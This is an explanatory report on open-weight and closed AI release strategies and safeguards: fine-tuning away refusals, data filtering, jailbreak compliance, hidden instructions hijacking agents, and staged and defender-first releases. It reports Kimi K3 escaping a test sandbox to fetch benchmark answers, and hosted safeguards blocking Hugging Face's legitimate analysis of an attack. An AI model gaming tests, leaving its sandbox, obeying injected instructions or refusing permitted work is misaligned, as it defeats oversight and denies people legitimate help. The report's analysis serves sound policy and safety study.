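Open weights let companies compete to run the same model. In September 2026, Xu and colleagues timed replies from the larger Apertus model on five commercial providers and on their own servers. An average reply took between 1.9 and 4.3 seconds, depending on who ran the model. A customer who dislikes one provider can switch to another and keep the same model, which nobody can do with a model that only its developer offers.

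The letter also makes the larger claim that open weights create competition among developers, chipmakers and cloud companies and spread AI's gains through the economy. The signatories cite no measurements of prices, market shares or new companies. Their claim is plausible, and open-source software did let many businesses start cheaply. But a small company can write competing software with a few laptops, while developing a competing frontier model requires raising money for an enormous amount of compute. Free weights therefore help companies that build products on models much more than those that want to train the next one.

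### Concentrated power, and the chips underneath

Landay's main worry about closed models is that a few companies decide who may use the technology, at what price and with whose values built in. He points to the American order in June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for every customer. The episode supports part of his claim, since customers who held the weights would have kept the models. But it is evidence only about the power to withdraw a service, and leaves open who will be able to build better models later.

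David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in Nature in 2024 that the word "open" can hide how much AI still depends on a few large companies. Someone who downloads a model for free may still have to rent a cloud company's servers to run it. Besides Microsoft and Nvidia, the letter's signatories include Amazon and CoreWeave, which would earn some of that rent, and the chipmakers AMD and Intel.

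Even the most open projects have these dependencies. BLOOM's developers trained it on Jean Zay's Nvidia chips. Apertus's developers used Alps, a Swiss supercomputer that also has Nvidia chips, and they rely on OpenAI's closed models to grade some of their tests. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia are paying $152 million for a shared infrastructure project that Ai2 leads. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) says $77 million of it comes from Nvidia, and the new machines use Nvidia's B300 chips.

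Supporters of public computing reply that ownership of the computer matters even when the chips come from abroad, because a public body decides what to run on it. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre granted the original Apertus team its computing time, according to the acknowledgements in *Apertus* (2025). The team had to share the centre's Alps supercomputer. During work on version 1.5, another project needed all of it for about two weeks, so the team trained Apertus at night and at weekends. But the researchers didn't have to convince a cloud company that Romansh was worth investing in. Ai2 adds that public projects can get more out of each chip by publishing their experiments. It estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort, and publication lets other groups avoid repeating that work.

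Projects can also reduce their dependence on a particular supplier. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully open model trained entirely on AMD chips, although AMD is also American and subject to the same export rules. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. OnPrem.ai compressed the larger Apertus model to fit on a single chip with 96 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital could run it on one machine in its own building.

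More public chips alone probably wouldn't bring these projects level with the best open-weight models. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token by a common rule of thumb, which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the original 70-billion-parameter Apertus. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5. Moonshot's more efficient design and greater experience may explain much of the difference. Training data may also contribute, because the Apertus team uses only openly available material and removes pages from websites whose owners have since opted out. Moonshot hasn't published its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much these limits weaken Apertus.

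## What happens to safeguards once weights are public?

The Apertus team could correct its model because testers found the fault before release, but faults can also be found afterwards. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July 2026. In August the model drew scrutiny for escaping a sealed test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot could change the copy on its own servers, but not any copies people had already downloaded.

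Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. UK AISI's guide *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains that many safeguards depend on the control a developer has when it hosts the model.

| Protection | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can look for suspicious requests | The developer can't see what happens on other people's machines |
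| Account bans | The developer can cut off a user | Nobody needs an account |
| Filters on questions and answers | The developer applies them to every request | Whoever runs the model can switch them off |
| Withdrawal | Ends access for everyone | Slows new downloads, but existing copies keep working |
| Later fixes | Reach all users at once | Reach only those who install them |
| Training to refuse | Users can't alter it | Lasts until someone trains it away |
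| Gaps in knowledge | Last until the developer or a user supplies the information | Last until someone supplies the information or trains it in |

Refusal training and gaps in knowledge are part of the weights, so every copy of the model has them. But anyone with the weights can change both.

Once a model's weights are public, removing its refusals takes little effort. UK AISI reports that people can take just minutes to undo even safeguards designed to resist tampering. Some attackers can skip this work because others have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

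### OpenAI built the most dangerous version it could

Developers usually report how often an open-weight model refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI point out that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, the researchers therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

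Researchers first trained a released model to stop refusing unsafe requests. The altered model refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. On one set of questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the altered one scored higher than human experts.

The researchers then gave the model more training in biology and hacking and compared it with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same. In hacking, training on 264 practice challenges made little difference. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

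OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss didn't reach that level either.

OpenAI therefore based its case for release on the model's limited ability rather than its refusals, which the researchers had already removed. Measuring ability is a much better test than counting refusals, but OpenAI was judging its own product. The researchers also didn't train the model on the dangerous text they had originally filtered out, and doing so might have made it more capable. On the other hand, they compared their altered model with unaltered versions of DeepSeek's and other companies' open models, so they may have overestimated how much gpt-oss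 added to what attackers could already get.

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could together reach a dangerous level even if each added only a little. Open models have improved a great deal since then. The British and American testers who tried Kimi K3 on the Chrome flaws in July 2026 also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network. TechInformed reported that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The 2025 finding about gpt-oss is weak evidence on whether publishing a model like Kimi K3 is safe.

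### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training away a refusal works because the model still has the knowledge it declined to share. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford tried to keep models from learning that knowledge at all. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary text, and the others from text with documents related to biological threats removed.

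Their strictest filter searched for suspect terms and dropped about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A gentler version used a small AI classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents, so that harmless biology could stay. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The researchers then tested the models on biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. In one question format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

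To see how long the gap in knowledge would last, the researchers trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it after 10,000 steps, each one an update to the weights. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, generally hadn't lasted more than a few dozen steps.

Ten thousand steps isn't much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be the bigger obstacle. The harmless research collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably require scarcer expertise. The need for such material could stop an amateur, but a government with a weapons programme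 would already have the experts.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. A second defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics, reduced this problem. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both extra training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can already find the right documents may not gain much from the model.

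Circuit breaking also quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the information that had been filtered out. An honest user, such as a health service training an open model on its clinical notes, could therefore remove a safeguard by accident.

OpenAI got a less encouraging result from filtering. It roughly halved several kinds of biology text in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that reduction. The most likely explanation is that the remaining half was enough to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove nearly all the relevant text, preferring to remove too much rather than too little.

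Their experiment shows that filtering can work, but they tested it only on small models answering short questions. The result may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger that carries out long tasks. They also suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive language.

Research in 2026 has given more reason to doubt the defences that developers add after training. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that researchers have tested defences with different attacks and different measures of success, which makes it hard to tell which defences are best. The paper provides a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences. It adjusts each attack to the model, because a poorly adjusted attack can make a weak defence look strong. In May,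 *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reported that such defences are vulnerable even to simple attacks.

### Moonshot reduces Kimi's hacking ability

Moonshot tested filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model close to the frontier. It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during later training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced the increase to security material in its general data and to security exercises. Moonshot removed both before releasing the weights and kept ordinary programming tasks.

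Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model receives the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the software run code chosen by the attacker.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
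| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the later training had raised the score by 57 points, and filtering removed fewer than ten of them, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained.

Two differences probably explain why Moonshot's filtering achieved less than the biology experiment. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training their models, while Moonshot started with Kimi K3, which could already write some exploits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training. Hacking also depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss mostly failed their hacking tests because it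 managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too soon. A model that gets better at long programming tasks will tend to overcome those weaknesses, even without training on hacking.

The filtering doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot much commercially. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, the released model scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%. A comparison with the unfiltered version's score would show the effect of filtering more directly. The filtering also leaves defenders with a slightly weaker tool. Moonshot argues that open models help them check old code that rarely gets a security review.

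Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending what freely available models could do. By its own figures it succeeded, since the unfiltered model would have beaten DeepSeek's and the released one didn't. But an attacker could still use DeepSeek's model. Filtering by one company won't reduce the hacking ability available to the public unless the makers of other strong open models also filter theirs. Most of those companies are Chinese, so safety rules that applied only inside a democratic coalition wouldn't cover them.

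Moonshot chose and ran the test, and Maier notes that outsiders can't check its comparison with closed models. The first British government results came on 8 December, when UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. No open-weight model had previously reached that level. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

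Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June, so the result fits Moonshot's statement that Kimi remained behind closed models at least three months old. It also confirms that the filtered model is still a powerful hacking tool. Moonshot's method can reduce a dangerous ability somewhat, but it cannot make a frontier-level programming model safe to publish.

### How much is openness, and how much is effort?

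A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals without altering its weights. Jailbreak tests therefore measure how well a developer trained its model to refuse, and they can be run on both open and closed models.

In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, published a comparison of Chinese and American models, using a common jailbreak with openly malicious requests. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, of the AI safety research group FAR.AI, tested Kimi in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026). FAR.AI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Security Stress Test*. NIST and FAR.AI used different requests and jailbreaks, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

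| Model | Tester | Complied with direct requests | Complied after a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | CAISI | – | 94% |
| American reference models | CAISI | – | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | FAR.AI | 0% | 98–100% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | FAR.AI | 0.3% | Up to 99.4% |

An unaltered open-weight model can apparently resist jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 did, so R1-0528's open weights don't explain the 94%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* lists gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, among the four American systems in CAISI's evaluation, and reports that the American models complied with between 5% and 12% of harmful requests under public jailbreaks.

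Yet OpenAI's researchers had trained the same gpt-oss to refuse almost nothing. The released model resisted jailbreaks because of OpenAI's safety work, but someone can remove that resistance because the weights are open. Better safety work by DeepSeek could have greatly reduced its 94% rate, but it couldn't have stopped a skilled person from altering the weights.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a clearer case of weak effort. FAR.AI got past its safeguards by reusing, unchanged, a jailbreak already published for the previous model. DeepSeek could have trained the new model to resist that jailbreak. It could also have tried to block it on its hosted service, where FAR.AI says it worked for anyone with access.

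CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. However, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop software exploits. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however strong they are.

Openness matters much less for safeguards that protect the person using the model. For example, a hospital's AI agent might read an email containing hidden instructions to send patient records to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it has been hijacked. NIST found that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as frontier American models to follow such malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

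A hospital has no reason to remove its own protection against hijacking, so publishing the weights doesn't defeat this safeguard. How well the developer trained the model matters more. When the health service chooses between a closed American model and an open Chinese one, its security depends largely on how well each resists such attacks. A criminal could strip the safeguards from the open model, but that endangers the public whether or not the hospital uses that model.

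### Closed models get jailbroken too

CAISI found that even the American models complied with 8% of malicious requests. Raconteur reported that UK AISI's early tests, which included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, suggested that even the most advanced systems were vulnerable to misuse. Concern about a possible jailbreak also prompted Washington's order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

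Hosted services can add filters that check questions before they reach the model. O'Brien and colleagues say these greatly reduce successful attacks but are unlikely to stop them all. OpenAI made a similar assumption when it tested gpt-oss on biology. It compared the altered model with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, which stood in for what a determined attacker could get from the hosted service. A fair comparison between open and closed models therefore can't assume that the closed model's safeguards always work.

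The main advantage of hosting a model is that the developer can respond to a jailbreak by banning accounts and changing its filters. This limits how long an attack stays useful, if the developer notices it. A company that ignores published jailbreaks, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro, gives up much of this advantage.

### What the UK institute advises

UK AISI says no current method can guarantee that an open-weight model is safe, and recommends combining several. Its technical staff consider two especially important, though they present their ratings as best guesses. One is filtering the training data, which reduces what the model can do. The other is a full-access audit, in which testers can alter the weights as an attacker would and measure the most harmful version they can produce. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way, although its own staff ran the main tests.

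The institute also sees some value in weaker measures. A developer can supply content filters with the weights. Users can easily switch these off, but they help prevent accidents and misuse by unskilled users. Hidden marks in the weights can help investigators trace a modified model to its source. Detailed documentation lets researchers understand what they are testing. If a published model proves dangerous, the developer can stop downloads and release a safer and better replacement, so fewer people have a reason to keep the old one.

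The institute lists withholding a high-risk model's weights as a strong defence. A developer cannot take weights back after publishing them, so it needs audit results before it decides. Moonshot offered only hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights. FAR.AI's jailbreak results appeared five days after publication and UK AISI's hacking results 34 days after publication, both too late to affect Moonshot's decision.

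## What ways of releasing a model lie between closed and open?

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro first through hosted access and then as open weights. Developers can also use several other release methods, and they can choose who gets access, how long each stage lasts and what users may do with the model.

### From fully closed to fully open

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) arranges the options along a line from closed to open, using models announced between 2018 and 2022. Solaiman was working at the model-sharing company Hugging Face and had earlier been the lead author of OpenAI's study of how to release GPT-2.

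At the closed end, people outside the developer can't use the model and may not know it exists. DeepMind announced its language model Gopher but kept it in-house. Outsiders can judge such a model only by the examples its developer chooses to show.

In a staged release, a developer releases a model in steps and checks for harm between steps. Each step might be a larger version of the model, or a move from hosted access to downloads. A leak can disrupt this schedule. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

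Hosted access can be as simple as a web page where people type requests. Developers can also offer an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the requests and makes systematic testing easier. Some APIs also allow fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies examples and the developer trains a separate version of the model on them without handing over the weights. A health service could use fine-tuning to teach a closed model to write discharge letters in the service's style, but it would have to send the developer some letters.

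In a gated download, the developer gives the weights file only to people it has approved. Solaiman considers this gate unreliable because a researcher can send the file to a colleague, though the gate still makes the file harder to get. Anyone can download open weights, and a fully open release adds the training data, code and documentation.

Solaiman found that releasing a model more openly makes outside research easier and misuse harder to control. She also noticed that after GPT-2, models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly open, while large companies tended to close their more powerful ones. Size is no longer a good guide to whether a model is open, since anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

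### A published model can still be out of reach

Few people can run Kimi K3, however. Moonshot recommends using at least 64 AI chips, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). A small hospital may be allowed to use the model but have no practical way to run it.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates whether a model is available from whether people can use it. It covers the hardware and money a model requires, the skill needed to operate it, and whether it works well for a particular user's language or task.

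By their figures, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision, with the longest text it can handle, takes 12 Nvidia H100 chips. At about $25,000 each, the chips would cost the hospital $300,000, plus servers and electricity. A compressed version needs eight chips, or $200,000. A hosted version cost $5 per million tokens sent in and $16 per million returned, so $300,000 would have paid for about 14 billion tokens in each direction. Owning the hardware makes sense only for a heavy user or one that highly values privacy and control. Smaller models are much cheaper to run, and some distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 work on a personal computer.

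How useful a model is also depends on the user's skill. A doctor who can't program may get more from a closed model with a good chat page than from free weights. Easy interfaces also help unskilled criminals, so a developer that hosts a model can spread both its benefits and its dangers further than one that publishes weights nobody can run. A model may also not work in the user's language. EuroLLM was free to download but almost useless for translating German into Sursilvan.

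### GPT-2 came out in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, which was new, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and fill social media with abuse. OpenAI therefore released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and held back three larger ones. The 355-million-parameter version followed in May and the 774-million version in August. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out 264 days after the announcement.

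Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that during those nine months OpenAI staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They were looking for low-skilled troublemakers and for people who could program well enough to build something like a spam tool. They also worried about well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers, but admitted they had little chance of seeing what those groups were doing.

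OpenAI found people on forums talking about misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was doing it. The talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. OpenAI attributed most of the talk to press coverage of GPT-2's announcement.

Four outside research groups studied the larger models before publication, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Cornell researchers picked the most readable fake news stories that GPT-2 had written and asked people whether they were credible. People found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The rate for the two largest versions was around 75%, statistically similar to that for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it picked up each ideology fairly quickly. OpenAI built a detector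 that recognised text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy, but warned that people could find ways around it.

So GPT-2 could do some of what OpenAI had feared. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it had found little misuse and partly because secrecy was no longer working. Students at Brown University had already published a similar model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also reproduced GPT-2, but decided not to publish his version after talking to researchers.

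Nobody can tell whether the delay prevented any harm, because there was no full, immediate release of GPT-2 to compare it with. The delay did give researchers time to produce the Cornell and Middlebury studies. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford report, proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access in later staged releases. Testers chosen by the developer might otherwise worry about losing their access if they published something unflattering.

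### Claude Mythos Preview went to defenders first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It decided against a general release, because attackers could use the model too and Anthropic didn't yet have safeguards to stop them. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software before others had the same capability, an approach known as defender-first release.

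Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave 11 launch partners access to a model through hosted services, without giving them the weights. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

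The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the internet company Cloudflare alone had found 400, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026).

Firefox is the best-documented case because its maker, Mozilla, published its own figures. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with Mythos Preview. Two versions earlier, a similar effort with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total in April, compared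 with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Not all of this was due to the new model. Mozilla's engineers had also built a system in which a model writes and runs a test for each bug it suspects, which weeds out false alarms. Some of the 423 bugs came from other models, older methods and outside reports. An attacker also usually has to combine several high-severity bugs to break into Firefox. But Mozilla did fix the bugs, and more than 100 people contributed code.

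Few open-source projects have 100 people to spare. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 of these projects, and by 22 May most of the flaws it had found were still unaddressed.

| Stage | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
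| Reported to the projects, some without a full check | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic pointed out that software makers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and that many of those periods had only just begun. It also acknowledged that volunteers were already overloaded and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. For the head start to help much, defenders need people to write and install patches as well as a model to find the flaws.

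The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was more suspicious in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He found it odd that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. He also rejected the common view that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. Schneier's complaint is stronger about comparisons between models. Outsiders can check the dozen bug reports that Mozilla released early, but researchers without access to Mythos can't test it and a rival on the same code.

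### Who was left out, and how access widened

European governments were among those without access. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU countries demanded access to Mythos after learning that it had found flaws in systems their banks and public services used every day. The Next Web reported that no European institution could see the findings. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation had come at short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI was meanwhile offering the European Commission access to a new model.

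At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join. On 2 June it admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that, for most of these partners, a successful attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with the partners whose software reaches the most people is sensible, but it favours them over, say, a small country's hospital system. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need such tools. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that it had admitted about 200 and wouldn't name the new ones.

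Access could also be delayed after an invitation. ENISA was still negotiating over the summer. In September, three months after Anthropic had agreed to give the agency access, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Techzine noted that the agency still lacked the newer version 5.1.

On 9 June, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of the model for the public, with safeguards that block cybersecurity work an attacker could also use. It kept Mythos 5, the less restricted version, for vetted organisations. A US government order on 12 June interrupted access to both. After the government lifted the order, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations with official approval.

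In August, business customers could start using Mythos 5 to scan their own code through Claude Security. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. In October, security teams could apply for one of three levels of access. By November, vetted life scientists could apply too, and the price per million input tokens had fallen from $25 for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

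This gave many more defenders access within seven months, but Anthropic still decided who qualified. OpenAI runs a similar programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such programmes give AI companies power over the whole security industry, because the companies help decide which defenders can use the best tools. In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work, but organisations were still applying to Anthropic in November. The Stanford report had proposed a similar body, a neutral board, in 2021.

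### Limits on what users can do

A developer can also let many people use a model but restrict what they do with it. Shevlane (2022) named this approach in *Structured Access*. The developer prevents users from getting around the restrictions by altering or copying the model. This works best when the model stays on the developer's servers.

Claude Security is a strict example. A hospital's engineers can have Mythos 5 scan the hospital's own software and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't use the scan to ask for an attack on somebody else's system.

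Under structured access, a developer may block legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. Safeguards on commercial hosted models blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis by running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the records away from outside companies. Commey notes that Hugging Face still recommended safeguards on hosted models but advised defenders to have their own model ready for such cases.

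Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can restrict their use mainly through a licence, such as BLOOM's, and these restrictions are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models even though their licence prohibited it.

Researchers sometimes need more access to a model than ordinary customers get. OpenAI lent GPT-2 to university groups under a contract. Biomedical databases such as UK Biobank have long given sensitive data only to approved scientists who agree to security rules, and Özcan and colleagues suggest sharing model weights the same way. Another option is a sandbox, a closed computing environment in which researchers can experiment with a model but can't take the weights away.

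Developers can also publish information about a model without releasing it. In May 2019, OpenAI released a collection of texts generated by all four versions of GPT-2, including the two it was still withholding, so that others could build detectors for such text and look for bias. Anthropic published a detailed report on Mythos Preview's abilities and safety tests when it announced the model. For unpatched software flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the details. The codes don't reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that it hasn't changed them.

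### Matching openness to risk

Özcan and colleagues want the evidence of a model's safety to determine how openly a developer may release it. Most models could stay freely available. If a frontier model passed an agreed danger threshold but was valuable to science, approved researchers could download it and others could use it in a sandbox. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open release, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

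Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds with experts in fields such as biosecurity, because formal international standards take too long. Setting specific thresholds is the hardest part, and they don't propose any. Their scheme also needs wide participation because, as they point out, one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

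*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) weighs the risks and benefits of publishing very capable models and looks at other ways to achieve what supporters of open source want. Some of those aims don't require publication. Auditors can examine a model on the developer's premises, and customers can adapt it through hosted fine-tuning. Low prices or public subsidies can bring in people who couldn't otherwise afford it. But a hospital that uses a hosted model has no copy of its own and could lose access.

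### Five questions to ask about a release

The table compares the main release methods on five questions that matter to developers, users and governments. Staged release has no row because at each stage the model is released in one of the listed forms.

| Release method | Can the developer monitor use? | Can it withdraw the model? | Can outsiders audit it? | Can users run it privately? | Can a government cut a country off? |
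|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Yes, all use is internal | Yes | Only by invitation | No | No foreign users to cut off |
| Hosted, fixed tasks only (Claude Security) | Yes | Yes | Very little | No | Yes |
| Hosted, open-ended requests | Yes | Yes | Partly, by testing its answers | No | Yes |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Partly, including how it changes with training | No | Yes |
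| Gated download | Only if recipients report back | Only by contract | Yes, by approved people | Yes, if approved and equipped | New downloads only |
| Open weights | No | No | Yes, but without the training data | Yes, with the hardware | Not from copies already there |
| Fully open | No | No | Yes, including the data | Yes, with the hardware | Not from copies already there |

People would call the first four rows "closed", although they range from a model that nobody outside the company has used to one that millions of people use every day. "Open" is also a broad label, since it covers models with and without published training data.

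A release method that allows monitoring, withdrawal or cutting off a country usually allows the other two, because all three depend on who controls the servers. Anthropic can ban a criminal from Mythos because every request passes through a service it controls, and the US government can use the same control to cut off a foreign hospital. A developer that keeps the power to ban users can't promise that no government will ever use it to cut off a country.

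Auditing depends less on the other release choices. A developer could let inspectors study the weights and training data without publishing either, and they would learn more than they could from an open-weight release with no documentation. Governments that disagree about publishing weights could still agree to require such access.

Closed models may also come to offer more privacy. Anthropic normally keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to look for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative in which the data stays on the customer's own systems, where automated checks run on it. A health service might find that easier to accept, though it still wouldn't have the model itself.

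Developers choose separately who gets access, which the table doesn't show. Mythos Preview was hosted in the same way as models offered to the public, but only about 50 organisations got access. A developer can also release one model in several ways at once. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model, which Anthropic offers to the public with strong safeguards and to vetted specialists with fewer.

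For a coalition, the gated download is the most interesting option. An allied government could run the model privately and keep it even if Washington later changed its mind, while adversaries would get nothing. But every ally with a copy would have to protect it from theft, because a single leak could make the model available to anyone.

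## When does withholding a model protect anyone?

Keeping a model's weights private protects people only from attackers who can't get something comparable elsewhere. A hostile intelligence agency may be able to steal the weights, distill the model or use one built in its own country. A hospital with a two-person computer security team can do none of these things. Withholding the model could therefore delay the hospital's access longer than the agency's.

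### The harm that a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues for judging an open release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with closed models, web searches and other existing tools. An open-weight model that describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same facts.

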